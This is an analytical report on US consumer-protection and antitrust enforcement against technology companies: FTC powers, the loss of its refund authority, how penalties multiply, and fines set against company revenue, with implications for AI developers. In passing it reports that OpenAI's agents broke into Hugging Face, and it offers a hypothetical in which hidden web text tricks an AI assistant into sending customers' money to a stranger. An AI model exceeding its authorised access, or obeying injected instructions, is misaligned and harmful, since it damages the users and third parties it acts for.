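# Consumer-protection enforcement and fines against large technology companies, and what they imply for AI developers

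## Who can hold a technology company to account under US consumer and competition law?

US consumer-protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers or harm them unfairly. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids businesses to fix prices, monopolize a market by illegitimate means, or buy a rival if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The main antitrust statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, and the main federal consumer-protection provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914. These laws are general and do not mention artificial intelligence. For two decades, US authorities have used them and similar state laws to police companies such as Google and Meta. They now also apply these laws to AI developers, the companies that build AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

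### Who can sue, and for what

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the only federal agency with a legal duty both to protect consumers and to promote competition across most of the economy, according to its Senate testimony (*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). It can bring a case in two ways (FTC, 2025). When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can issue a complaint, which an administrative law judge inside the agency hears. The judge's decision can be appealed to the commissioners and then to a federal court. If the FTC wins, the company must stop the illegal conduct. Alternatively, the agency can go straight to a federal court and ask for an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it.

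A company can settle an FTC case by accepting a consent order, which is binding but does not require it to admit liability. Getting money is harder for the FTC because it can rarely fine a company for a first offense, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling ended its main method of getting refunds for consumers.

The Justice Department represents the federal government in court. Its role in consumer protection is narrow but important. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the US Attorney General can sue for penalties when a company breaks a final FTC order. The department also enforces antitrust law in its own right and is the only enforcer that can bring criminal antitrust charges.

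State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sue under their own states' consumer-protection laws because the FTC Act gives them no powers. Many of these laws resemble Section 5, and most allow penalties for a first offense, which can make a state a useful partner for the FTC. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland settled their case against Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealers accused of deceptive pricing. More than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds, and the FTC says Maryland will administer both the refunds and the civil penalty. States also win large sums without the FTC's help. In August 2026 they obtained a settlement of up to $17.1 billion from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

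Private plaintiffs, the people and businesses harmed, cannot sue under the FTC Act either, because it gives them no right to do so (a "private right of action"). They rely on state consumer laws that do, and on the older law of contracts, negligence and defective products. Many never reach court, because the terms of service they accepted often require private arbitration and rule out class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same claim.

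| Enforcer | Unfair or deceptive practices | Antitrust violations |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Cease-and-desist order, injunction; in some cases refunds and civil penalties | Cease-and-desist order, injunction; civil penalties for breaking an order |
| Justice Department | Civil penalties for breaking an FTC order | Injunction, criminal prosecution; triple damages for the federal government's own losses |
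| State attorneys general | Under state law, usually an injunction, refunds and civil penalties | Injunction; triple damages on behalf of residents |
| Private plaintiffs | Under state law, usually damages and sometimes an injunction | Injunction; triple damages for their own losses |

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and the two adjectives carry separate tests.

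A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A claim or omission is material if it would affect what the consumer buys or does. If a company advertises a chatbot as able to do all the work of a human receptionist and it cannot, a customer who pays for it has bought it because of a false statement. Under its policy statement from the 1980s, which still defines the test, the FTC also treats an omission as deceptive when the missing information was necessary to keep a claim or a sale from misleading people.

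A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant with access to its customers' bank accounts, knowing that text hidden on a web page can trick the assistant into sending money to a stranger. The injury is substantial, and customers cannot reasonably avoid it because they cannot see the flaw. The company would argue that the assistant's convenience for customers who lose no money outweighs the injury. The FTC would answer that a simple confirmation step would have prevented the thefts and kept the convenience.

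A deception case doesn't require this weighing, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out. Implied claims and half-truths count, and a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a small share of consumers. Deception cases are therefore easier to bring, and the FTC has relied on deception in its actions over exaggerated claims for AI products. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, lists four such actions, involving DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado.

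Unfairness is more open to dispute. In 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that the possibility that customers would misuse the tool was not enough. Ferguson later became chair, and by the end of 2025 the FTC had vacated the order (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

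### Why laws that do not mention AI apply to it

Both tests concern what happens to the consumer, whatever the technology, so a false claim about a chatbot falls under Section 5 just as a false claim about a vacuum cleaner does. The statute covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations" but exempts a short list of businesses that have their own regulators, such as banks and airlines. AI developers are not on that list. The FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members, which excludes many nonprofits and could matter to research organizations.

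In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement confirming that AI products and services are not exempt from Section 5, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The rest of the proposal is contentious. The FTC's theory is that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it steers the answers toward undisclosed ideological goals. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the digital-rights group EFF objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urged the agency to withdraw the text and return to protecting consumers. So even a fierce opponent of the proposal wants the FTC to police this market, and the dispute is mainly about what the law forbids AI companies to do rather than whether it applies to them.

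Ferguson has taken the same position on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. At a Reuters event in September 2026, the FTC chair compared an agent to a tool and argued that when a tool does what someone told it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison works less well when an agent does something nobody asked for. But Section 5 does not require proof that the company intended the harm, so that weakness matters less here than it would under a criminal statute.

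### Fines, refunds and other remedies

News reports often call any large payment a fine. An invented example helps distinguish fines from other payments. A company sells an AI tax assistant to 100,000 people at $60 each, and its website falsely states that accountants check the answers. The company takes in $6 million, of which $4 million is profit. Customers who relied on wrong answers pay another $3 million in late fees.

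Restitution gives customers back what they paid, up to $6 million. Disgorgement takes the $4 million profit away from the company, whether or not the money goes to customers. Damages compensate people for what they lost, and here they would include the $3 million in late fees, which restitution and disgorgement don't cover. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. A civil penalty, or fine, is a punishment paid to a government, and it need not match anyone's loss or gain. An injunction would make the company drop the claim or hire the accountants. It doesn't require a payment, but complying may cost the company more than a fine would.

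A settlement ends the case by agreement and can combine any of these. The company usually admits nothing, and part of the sum may be refunds, so the total is a fine only if the terms make it one.

### How penalties multiply

Congress set the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC order at $10,000 per violation. Inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. That amount dates from January 2025. It still applied in 2026 because, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026), there was no cost-of-living adjustment for the new year.

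A $53,088 penalty is tiny compared with a large technology company's revenue, but the maximum total depends on the number of violations. Suppose the tax-software company was already under an FTC order that banned false claims about its product, and the sentence about accountants stayed on its website for 90 days. If the statement counts as one violation, the maximum is $53,088. If each day counts as a violation, the maximum is about $4.8 million, and if each of the 100,000 customers counts, it is about $5.3 billion.

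The statute only partly settles which count is right. Each violation is a separate offense, and when a company keeps failing to obey an order, each day counts as one. The company would argue that a sentence left on a website is a single continuing failure, while the government would argue that each sale broke the order again. Even if the government wins this argument, it will not collect $5.3 billion from a firm with $6 million in revenue. Under the U.S. Code, judges setting penalties for breaches of FTC rules must consider the company's culpability, past conduct, ability to pay and the effect on its ability to stay in business. Courts weigh similar factors when a company has broken an order. The multiplied figure is best read as a maximum, which gives the government leverage in settlement talks. State laws usually set penalties per violation too, so the same dispute arises under them.

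### From harm to sanction

A harm leads to a sanction only if a law covers the conduct, somebody detects it, the evidence proves it, an enforcer is able and willing to act, and that enforcer collects the penalty. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of harms would lead to a sanction, and a company weighing the risk would treat a $30 million fine as an expected cost of about $10 million.

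The first step can fail even when the conduct is serious. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. At a Senate hearing that Zweifel-Keegan describes, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that such laws are poorly equipped to impose liability for the actions of autonomous agents. Section 5 doesn't require intentional access, but it protects consumers, so the FTC would have to show how the break-in injured or misled them.

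The FTC can easily detect a violation when the victims notice it. Americans sent the agency more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2025. But customers cannot see how an AI developer stores conversations or what its agents did overnight, so in these cases the FTC depends on its power to compel evidence. Its consumer-protection staff can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents, give testimony or answer written questions before any lawsuit is filed. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

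The agency has begun to press AI developers in this way. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two weeks later Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC had sent the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The press called them subpoenas, but they were presumably civil investigative demands, because the FTC's consumer-protection bureau is not allowed to use subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

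Violations can also be hard to prove, because the company that runs an AI system holds most of the evidence about it. Ferguson has argued that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized an agent's task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. If a developer keeps no such logs, an investigator may have little evidence.

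Willingness to enforce these laws varies with who is in office. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025), speaking as head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, called where to spend resources a central question for any law enforcement agency. Mufarrige argued that the FTC should use Section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence satisfies the unfairness test. The FTC's previous leadership read the agency's powers more broadly, as the Rytr case shows. State attorneys general make enforcement less dependent on one agency's priorities, though the FTC has started to contest some state laws. In its July proposal, the FTC argues that federal law preempts, or displaces, any state law that would require an AI company to deceive its customers, and it singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence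 Act in the press release (FTC, 2026). That argument does not apply to the states' own bans on deception, which attorneys general mostly use.

Winning in court does not guarantee that the money will be collected. In a case against an alleged debt-relief scam, the individual defendants agreed to turn over assets worth about $12.8 million, and in April 2026 FTC staff were still seeking a judgment to recover another $6.2 million from the companies' frozen accounts. In that case, there was still money to recover. A large technology company can pay almost any sum a court is likely to award, but a small AI developer that has already spent its investors' money may be unable to pay, and the prospect of a larger award would then do little to deter it.

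## Why can the FTC rarely fine a company for a first offence?

The FTC cannot collect a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5 alone. The company must also have broken an FTC order, an FTC rule or a more specific statute, or have known that the agency had already condemned the same conduct in a case against someone else. The FTC did win refunds for first offenses for about forty years, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency had misread its own statute.

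### What each power yields

If a company breaks only Section 5 and the FTC brings the case before its own judge, the most the agency can get is a cease-and-desist order. The order can require the company to run advertisements correcting its earlier ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022), but it cannot make the company pay. The FTC can instead go to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a judge issue an injunction, but the agency has obtained no money under that section since 2021.

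An FTC order normally becomes final 60 days after the company receives it, according to the agency's overview of its powers. From then on, Section 5(l) makes the company liable for a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of the order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for breaking an earlier order.

| What the company did | Civil penalty | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Broke Section 5 for the first time | None | Only after a final FTC order, and only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent |
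| Broke a final FTC order | Up to $53,088 per violation | Possible, if the court thinks them appropriate |
| Broke an FTC trade rule, or a statute that Congress treats like one | Up to $53,088 per violation, if the company knew or should have known of the ban | Yes, whatever the company knew |
| Did what the FTC had condemned in a litigated case against another company | Up to $53,088 per violation, if the company actually knew the conduct was unlawful | As for a first breach of Section 5 |

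Before the FTC seeks a penalty, it must notify the Justice Department, which then has 45 days to bring the case itself and often does. If the department does not act in that time, the FTC can sue on its own.

One reason to go easy on first offenders is that "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad words, and a company may not know that they cover a practice until somebody rules on it. An order or a specific rule makes clear what is prohibited. The weakness of this design is that a company that tells a plain lie also escapes a penalty for its first offence.

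### How the FTC lost its main source of refunds

The FTC lost its refund power in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a payday-loan case that the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) decided unanimously. Between 2008 and 2012, companies controlled by Scott Tucker made more than 5 million payday loans online. The main terms suggested that a customer who borrowed $300 would repay $390. But under the fine print the loan renewed automatically, and a customer who missed this could end up paying $975. The deceptive charges came to more than $1.3 billion. In 2012 the FTC skipped its own administrative process, sued Tucker in federal court under Section 13(b), and eventually won an injunction and an order to pay $1.27 billion.

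Congress added Section 13(b) in 1973, mainly so that the FTC could halt a practice while it decided whether the practice was legal. The section also allows a "permanent injunction" in "proper cases," and from the late 1970s the FTC used those words to seek refunds and disgorgement as well. Appeals courts accepted this for decades, and it became the agency's normal method. In fiscal year 2019 the FTC filed 49 complaints in federal court and 21 in its own tribunal, and its court cases produced $723.2 million in redress or disgorgement.

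Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, began with the word "injunction," which normally means an order governing future conduct rather than restitution for past conduct. The rest of the section also concerns current or future conduct. It covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and it deals mostly with temporary orders. Breyer's best argument came from Section 19, which Congress passed two years later. It lets courts order refunds, but only within set deadlines and only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent. Congress would hardly have written those limits if the FTC could already get the money without them.

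The FTC could cite Supreme Court decisions from 1946 and 1960 that read a power to forbid conduct as including a power to order repayment. Congress had also amended the FTC Act in 1994 and 2006 without disturbing the lower courts' reading of it. Breyer answered that the older cases concerned different statutes and that isolated amendments did not amount to approval. He left Congress to decide whether consumers needed a better remedy.

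The agency's current leadership accepts the ruling. Ferguson (2026) conceded in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC "was wrong" about Section 13(b). The statement accompanied the Lindsay Automotive settlement, which illustrates what the agency lost. Maryland receives the $3.1 million civil penalty, and the refunds go only to customers of the group's Maryland dealership and to Maryland residents who traveled to its Virginia dealerships. A Virginian who bought a car in Virginia after seeing the same kind of false price gets nothing from the order.

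The ruling's total cost to consumers is hard to estimate. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, compares $11.2 billion in refunds in the five years before it with $2 billion in the five years after, in the committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*. But one case probably accounts for most of the earlier total. In 2020 the FTC reported that Volkswagen had repaid more than $9.5 billion to buyers of diesel cars it had falsely advertised as clean. If the $11.2 billion includes that money, all the other cases from those years returned less than $2 billion, about as much as in the five years after the ruling.

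The FTC's annual figures suggest a real fall, from $723.2 million won in fiscal 2019 to $337.3 million sent to consumers in 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the FTC sometimes sends out money years after it wins a case. No total can reflect the cases in which the FTC settled for less because it no longer had a claim to money.

### The slower route to refunds

Section 19 still allows refunds for a first offense, but the FTC has to win two cases. It must first obtain a cease-and-desist order from its own tribunal and defend it through any appeals, then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The administrative case has to begin within three years of the violation, and the lawsuit within one year of the final order.

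The dishonesty test is harder to meet than Section 5, which does not require intent. So a company that had decent grounds for believing its advertising can lose the administrative case and still keep the money it made from it.

The first stage alone can take years. The FTC began an administrative case against Asbury Automotive Group, another chain of car dealers, in August 2024. By January 2026 it had postponed the evidentiary hearing until August 2026 (Gansborg and Bigelow, 2026, *FTC Administrative Action Delayed as Dealer Group Presses for Reconsideration*). Meanwhile, Asbury was asking federal courts to rule that the Constitution bars the agency from trying such claims before an in-house judge. A company that can afford the lawyers can therefore challenge the tribunal before anyone decides whether the company deceived its customers.

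### Why new rules are slow

A trade rule would avoid much of this, because the FTC can seek penalties and refunds from a company that breaks one even if it has never sued that company before. But such rules are hard to make. Most federal agencies publish a proposal, invite comments and issue a final text. For rules on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC must follow a longer procedure set by Congress in the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975.

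Under that procedure, the agency needs reason to believe the practice is prevalent. It has to publish an advance notice before the proposal, define the forbidden conduct "with specificity," and offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. Each added step gives opponents another ground for challenging the rule. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits.

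The Congressional Research Service noted in 2022 that the FTC had rarely used this rulemaking power. The agency has since used it for a 2024 rule that bans sellers from posing as a government body or another business. A rule against false safety claims for AI products would be harder to write, because the FTC would have to show that such claims were common and define them precisely while both the products and the advertising kept changing. Congress can exempt the agency from this procedure, as it did in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which lets the FTC write rules in the ordinary way.

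### Putting companies on notice

The FTC can also seek penalties without a new rule. If it has ruled in a litigated case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly does the same thing. To establish that knowledge, it sends companies a "notice of penalty offenses" listing conduct it has already found unfair or deceptive.

The FTC's penalty offense authority had fallen out of use when Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, and Samuel Levine argued for reviving it. They wanted the FTC to notify whole industries at once, partly because Section 13(b) was under threat in the Supreme Court, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Resurrects Its Penalty Offense Authority in a Big Way*. The agency took their advice and sent almost 1,900 notices, by JD Supra's count. In 2022 it announced its first use of the power in many years, according to Kirkland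 & Ellis' *The FTC's Newly Rediscovered Penalty Offense Authority* (2022).

It is unclear how well these notices will hold up in court. Hunton's *FTC Issues Notice of Penalty Offenses to Over 700 Retailers* notes that the decisions behind one batch, sent to more than 700 companies, date from 1941 to 1984. An old decision can still apply, since a fake testimonial deceives people online just as it does in a newspaper, but the decision has to fit the new conduct. In the Hopkins Dodge case, the Eighth Circuit found that none of the decisions the FTC had cited condemned the practice at issue, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Notice of Penalty Offense Letters* (2021).

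The FTC explains that a consent order with one company gives it no basis for fining others. When an AI developer settles over a false claim, its competitors may learn what the FTC objects to, but the agency can't fine them because of that settlement.

### Amazon Prime and an invented chatbot

Amazon's 2025 settlement over its Prime subscriptions was so large partly because the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) allows the FTC to seek penalties for a first offense. The FTC has this power because Congress treats a breach of ROSCA like a breach of a trade rule. Under ROSCA, companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online must disclose the material terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel.

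In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon under both ROSCA and Section 5, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Customers had to confirm a cancellation three times, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Before the jury trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had collected billing information before disclosing material terms, and rejected its argument that the law was too vague. The FTC also had internal documents in which Amazon staff called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer."

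Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial for $2.5 billion. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty, half of it due within 14 days, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The other $1.5 billion was for refunds of up to $51 each to an estimated 35 million customers, as Fortune (2025) reported. Amazon responded that it works hard to make joining and canceling clear and simple. If each of the 35 million customers counted as one violation, the theoretical maximum penalty would have been about $1.9 trillion, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay. Penalties under this statute are also unusual, and the FTC said that Amazon's was only its third.

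Now suppose a chatbot maker has never been under an FTC order. It sells a year's access for $50, without automatic renewal, and claims on its website that independent experts have tested the chatbot and found that it never encourages self-harm. No such tests took place. Two million people buy access, which brings in $100 million.

The claim is plainly deceptive, and the FTC could ask a court to forbid it but could not collect a civil penalty. To recover the $100 million, the FTC would have to use the slow Section 19 process, where it would probably meet the dishonesty standard because the maker invented the tests. If the maker had run real tests and exaggerated the results, refunds would be less certain. In either case, the maker would keep the money for years, and the FTC could at most make it repay what it took from the original sales. If the maker had a 50% chance of having to repay everything,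 it would still expect to keep $50 million of its revenue.

Small changes in the facts could make a penalty possible. If access renewed automatically, ROSCA would apply, and the FTC might argue that the safety claim was one of the material terms. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Enforcement Priorities* notes that the agency interprets "material terms" broadly. The FTC has also issued a notice of penalty offenses about product claims that lack adequate evidence. If the maker had received that notice, and the earlier decisions it rests on applied to a claim about a chatbot, the agency could seek penalties.

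The law firm also observes that the FTC appears to be concentrating on statutes and rules that carry civil penalties. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but false safety claims could get less attention than subscription traps even when the false claims do more harm.

### Attempts to restore the lost power

Since the 2021 ruling, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to restore the FTC's refund power. The House passed a bill with bipartisan support in the 2021–22 Congress, but it never became law. In April 2026, Senator Cantwell and five other senators introduced the Consumer Protection Remedies Act, her third attempt according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats introduce bill to restore FTC's 13(b) authority* (2026). The bill went to the Commerce Committee the same day. Three House Democrats reintroduced their chamber's version in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's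 *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026). Neither bill has become law.

Ferguson has asked Congress for this authority, so the FTC is not the obstacle. *Senate bill would boost FTC authority to return money from scams* (Weingarten, 2026) reported that two Republican commissioners and Cantwell found common ground on the issue at a Senate hearing.

Business groups want limits on any restored power. The US Chamber of Commerce has argued that the FTC should have to meet Section 19's dishonesty test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The Chamber is concerned about fair notice, and thinks a company that made an honest mistake about a vague standard should not have to hand over years of revenue. Several witnesses at a congressional hearing replied that the test would deprive the FTC of flexibility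 in recovering consumers' money. Some commentators also saw a constitutional problem in the 2021 House bill, which would have applied to cases already in progress.

Fair notice is a good argument against fining first offenders but a weaker one against making them pay refunds, which return money that customers would not have paid had they known the truth. The argument still has some force against refunds, because a company that has spent its revenue on running the product may have to refund far more than it made in profit.

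Another objection is that the FTC overreached for decades. Washington Legal Foundation's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC* (2021) welcomed the ruling as a correction of courts that had given the agency powers Congress never granted. But this objection concerns who should grant the power, so it is not a reason for Congress to withhold it now. Congress has already given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, express authority to seek disgorgement. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC need not show that investors lost money, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 15* (2026), a digest from the state attorneys general's national association.

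The 2026 bills would restore refunds and disgorgement, but they would not let the FTC fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. In the chatbot example, the maker would have to repay its customers sooner but would face no further punishment. Congress could allow first-offence fines for AI developers by passing a law on AI safety claims and treating a breach of it like a breach of a trade rule, as it did with subscriptions.

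## How large have the fines been, measured against the companies that paid them?

Since 2012, most of the largest fines and settlements against Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have been about 1% or less of the company's annual revenue. The main exceptions are Facebook's $5 billion penalty of 2019, the states' 2026 settlement with Meta, and two European fines on Google.

The table ranks the main cases by the announced sum as a share of the company's revenue in the financial year of the announcement, or in 2025 for the 2026 cases. A "fine" is a sum that an authority imposed, and an "agreed penalty" is a civil penalty that a company accepted to end a case. A "settlement" is a payment that is not wholly a penalty, or that the terms do not call a penalty. The European fines come under competition law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the European Union's privacy law), or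 the Digital Markets Act (DMA, which sets extra rules for very large platforms known as "gatekeepers").

| Company | Year | Authority | Law | Sum announced | After appeal | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2026 | State attorneys general | Mainly state consumer law | Settlement, up to $17.1bn | – | 8.5% |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2019 | FTC and Justice Department | Breach of an FTC order | Agreed penalty, $5bn | – | 7.1% |
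| Google (Android) | 2018 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €4.34bn | €4.125bn, final in 2026 | 3.7% |
| Google (Shopping) | 2017 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €2.42bn | Unchanged, final in 2024 | 2.5% |
| Google (AdSense) | 2019 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €1.49bn | Annulled in 2024; Commission appealed | 1.0% |
| Meta | 2023 | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Fine, €1.2bn | Meta appealed | 1.0% |
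| Microsoft | 2013 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €561m | Unchanged | 0.9% |
| Google (advertising technology) | 2025 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €2.95bn | Google appealed | 0.9% |
| Meta | 2024 | Texas | State biometric privacy law | Settlement, $1.4bn | – | 0.9% |
| Meta | 2024 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €798m | Meta appealed | 0.5% |
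| Apple | 2024 | European Commission | EU competition law | Fine, €1.84bn | Apple appealed | 0.5% |
| Apple | 2020 | French competition authority | Competition law | Fine, €1.1bn | €372m | 0.4% |
| Amazon | 2025 | FTC | ROSCA and Section 5 | Settlement, $2.5bn ($1bn of it a penalty) | – | 0.3% |
| Google | 2025 | Texas | State privacy and consumer law | Settlement, $1.375bn | – | 0.3% |
| Amazon | 2021 | Italian competition authority | Competition law | Fine, €1.13bn | About €750m | 0.3% |
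| Google | 2026 | European Commission | DMA | Two fines, €890m in all | No ruling | 0.3% |
| Google (Play Store) | 2023 | State attorneys general | Antitrust and consumer law | Settlement, $700m | – | 0.2% |
| Amazon | 2021 | Luxembourg data protection authority | GDPR | Fine, €746m | Upheld by a first court in 2025 | 0.2% |
| Apple | 2025 | European Commission | DMA | Fine, €500m | Apple appealed | 0.1% |
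| Meta | 2025 | European Commission | DMA | Fine, €200m | Meta appealed | 0.1% |
| Google (YouTube) | 2019 | FTC and New York | Children's privacy law | Agreed penalty, $170m | – | 0.1% |
| Google | 2012 | FTC | Breach of an FTC order | Agreed penalty, $22.5m | – | 0.04% |

The table leaves out private class actions, such as Meta's $725 million privacy settlement of 2023. It also leaves out the €13 billion that Apple had to pay Ireland after a 2024 ruling by the EU's top court, because that was back tax rather than a fine.

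### How the yardstick changes the impression

In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under EU competition law for favoring its own online advertising exchange (Euronews, 2025). Google's parent company, Alphabet, recorded the fine as a $3.5 billion charge. Alphabet's revenue that year was about $403 billion, so the fine equaled 0.9% of annual revenue, or about three days' worth.

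The same fine looks much bigger when measured against profit. AP's *Alphabet* (2025) reported that Alphabet earned $34.98 billion in the quarter in which it recorded the charge, so the fine equaled a tenth of that quarter's profit. Alphabet (2025) reported that its operating income grew 9% from a year earlier and would have grown 22% without the fine. But the $3.5 billion fine was less than 0.1% of the company's market value, which was about $4.3 trillion at the price at which Alphabet sold new shares in June 2026.

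Revenue is the best of these measures for comparing companies because it is fairly stable and EU law sets maximum fines as a share of it. However, it does not reflect costs. Amazon keeps far less of each dollar of sales than Meta does, so a fine of 1% of revenue takes a larger share of Amazon's profit.

Profit allows for this, but it can vary greatly from one year to the next. Alphabet (2026) reported net income of $28.2 billion for the second quarter of 2025 and $112.2 billion for the same quarter of 2026. The advertising fine would have been 12% of the first figure and 3% of the second. Profit also can't be used to measure a fine against a company that makes a loss, as many AI developers do.

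The states' settlement with Meta equals 1.17% of the company's market value, according to *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement is 12x the second largest big tech privacy* (Hong, 2026). Market value reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so almost any single payment looks small beside it. The settlement is 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which *Meta joins a list of corporations that have settled cases for billions* (Chapman, 2026) gives as $201 billion. But Meta would pay over a decade, so the average annual cost would be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

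None of these comparisons measures what the company gained by breaking the law, which would matter more to a company deciding whether to break it.

### Small federal penalties and large state settlements

Most US federal penalties against these companies have been small, partly because the FTC can rarely fine a first offense. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, in breach of an earlier order. That was about four hours of its revenue at the time. Microsoft paid $20 million in 2023 over data it had collected from children using its Xbox consoles. The two large federal sums came in cases where the FTC could seek fines, because Facebook had broken an order and Amazon faced a claim under ROSCA. TikTok also settled a children's privacy case for $400 million in 2026.

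Comparing fines alone makes US antitrust enforcement look weaker than it is, partly because federal enforcers cannot seek a fine in a civil monopoly case. After a judge ruled that Google had broken antitrust law in the search market, the final judgment of December 2025 restricted how the company distributes its services and required it to share some search data with competitors, but imposed no fine. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion in its Android case, which concerned similar conduct.

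States can seek penalties for a first offense, and in July 2024 Texas obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta, payable over five years. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton had sued over facial recognition software that collected users' data without permission, according to Schwartz in *Meta agrees to $1.4 billion settlement with Texas*. The state's biometric privacy law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta had already stopped using the software by the time it settled. A spokesperson said the company was pleased to resolve the matter and might build data centers in Texas, so the case doesn't seem to have deterred Meta from doing business there.

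Texas then settled with Google in May 2025 for $1.375 billion. Paxton had accused the company of tracking people's locations, recording their activity in its "incognito" browsing mode and collecting their voiceprints and facial geometry, all without proper consent. The settlement was about three and a half times the $391.5 million that 40 other states together obtained from Google in 2022 over location tracking, though the Texas claims covered more than location.

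Texas has about 9% of the US population. If every state had obtained as much per resident from Meta as Texas did in 2024, the total would have been about $15 billion. By this comparison, the $17.1 billion settlement of 2026 is less of a break with the past than its size suggests.

Companies in other industries had agreed to pay US authorities such sums long before. Bank of America settled for $16.65 billion in 2014 over mortgage-backed securities, and BP later agreed to pay $20 billion for the Deepwater Horizon spill. But only $5 billion of the bank's settlement was a cash penalty, while about $7 billion was relief for struggling homeowners, and BP got roughly 16 years to pay.

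### European competition fines, from announcement to payment

European competition fines have been larger and more regular than US federal penalties, mainly because the Commission can impose them for a first offense without going to court. To set a fine, the Commission takes up to 30% of the company's annual sales in the affected European market, multiplies it by the number of years the infringement lasted, and adjusts the result for aggravating or mitigating circumstances and for deterrence. The fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year.

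The Commission's fines against Google have been well below that limit. The 2018 Android fine was a little under half of the maximum, and the 2025 advertising fine was about a tenth. Because the calculation starts from sales in one market, a company that earns a lot elsewhere tends to pay a smaller share of its total revenue.

Between 2017 and 2019, the Commission fined Google three times, for a total of more than $8 billion, according to AP (2026). Seven years after the last fine, two are final and the third is still in dispute.

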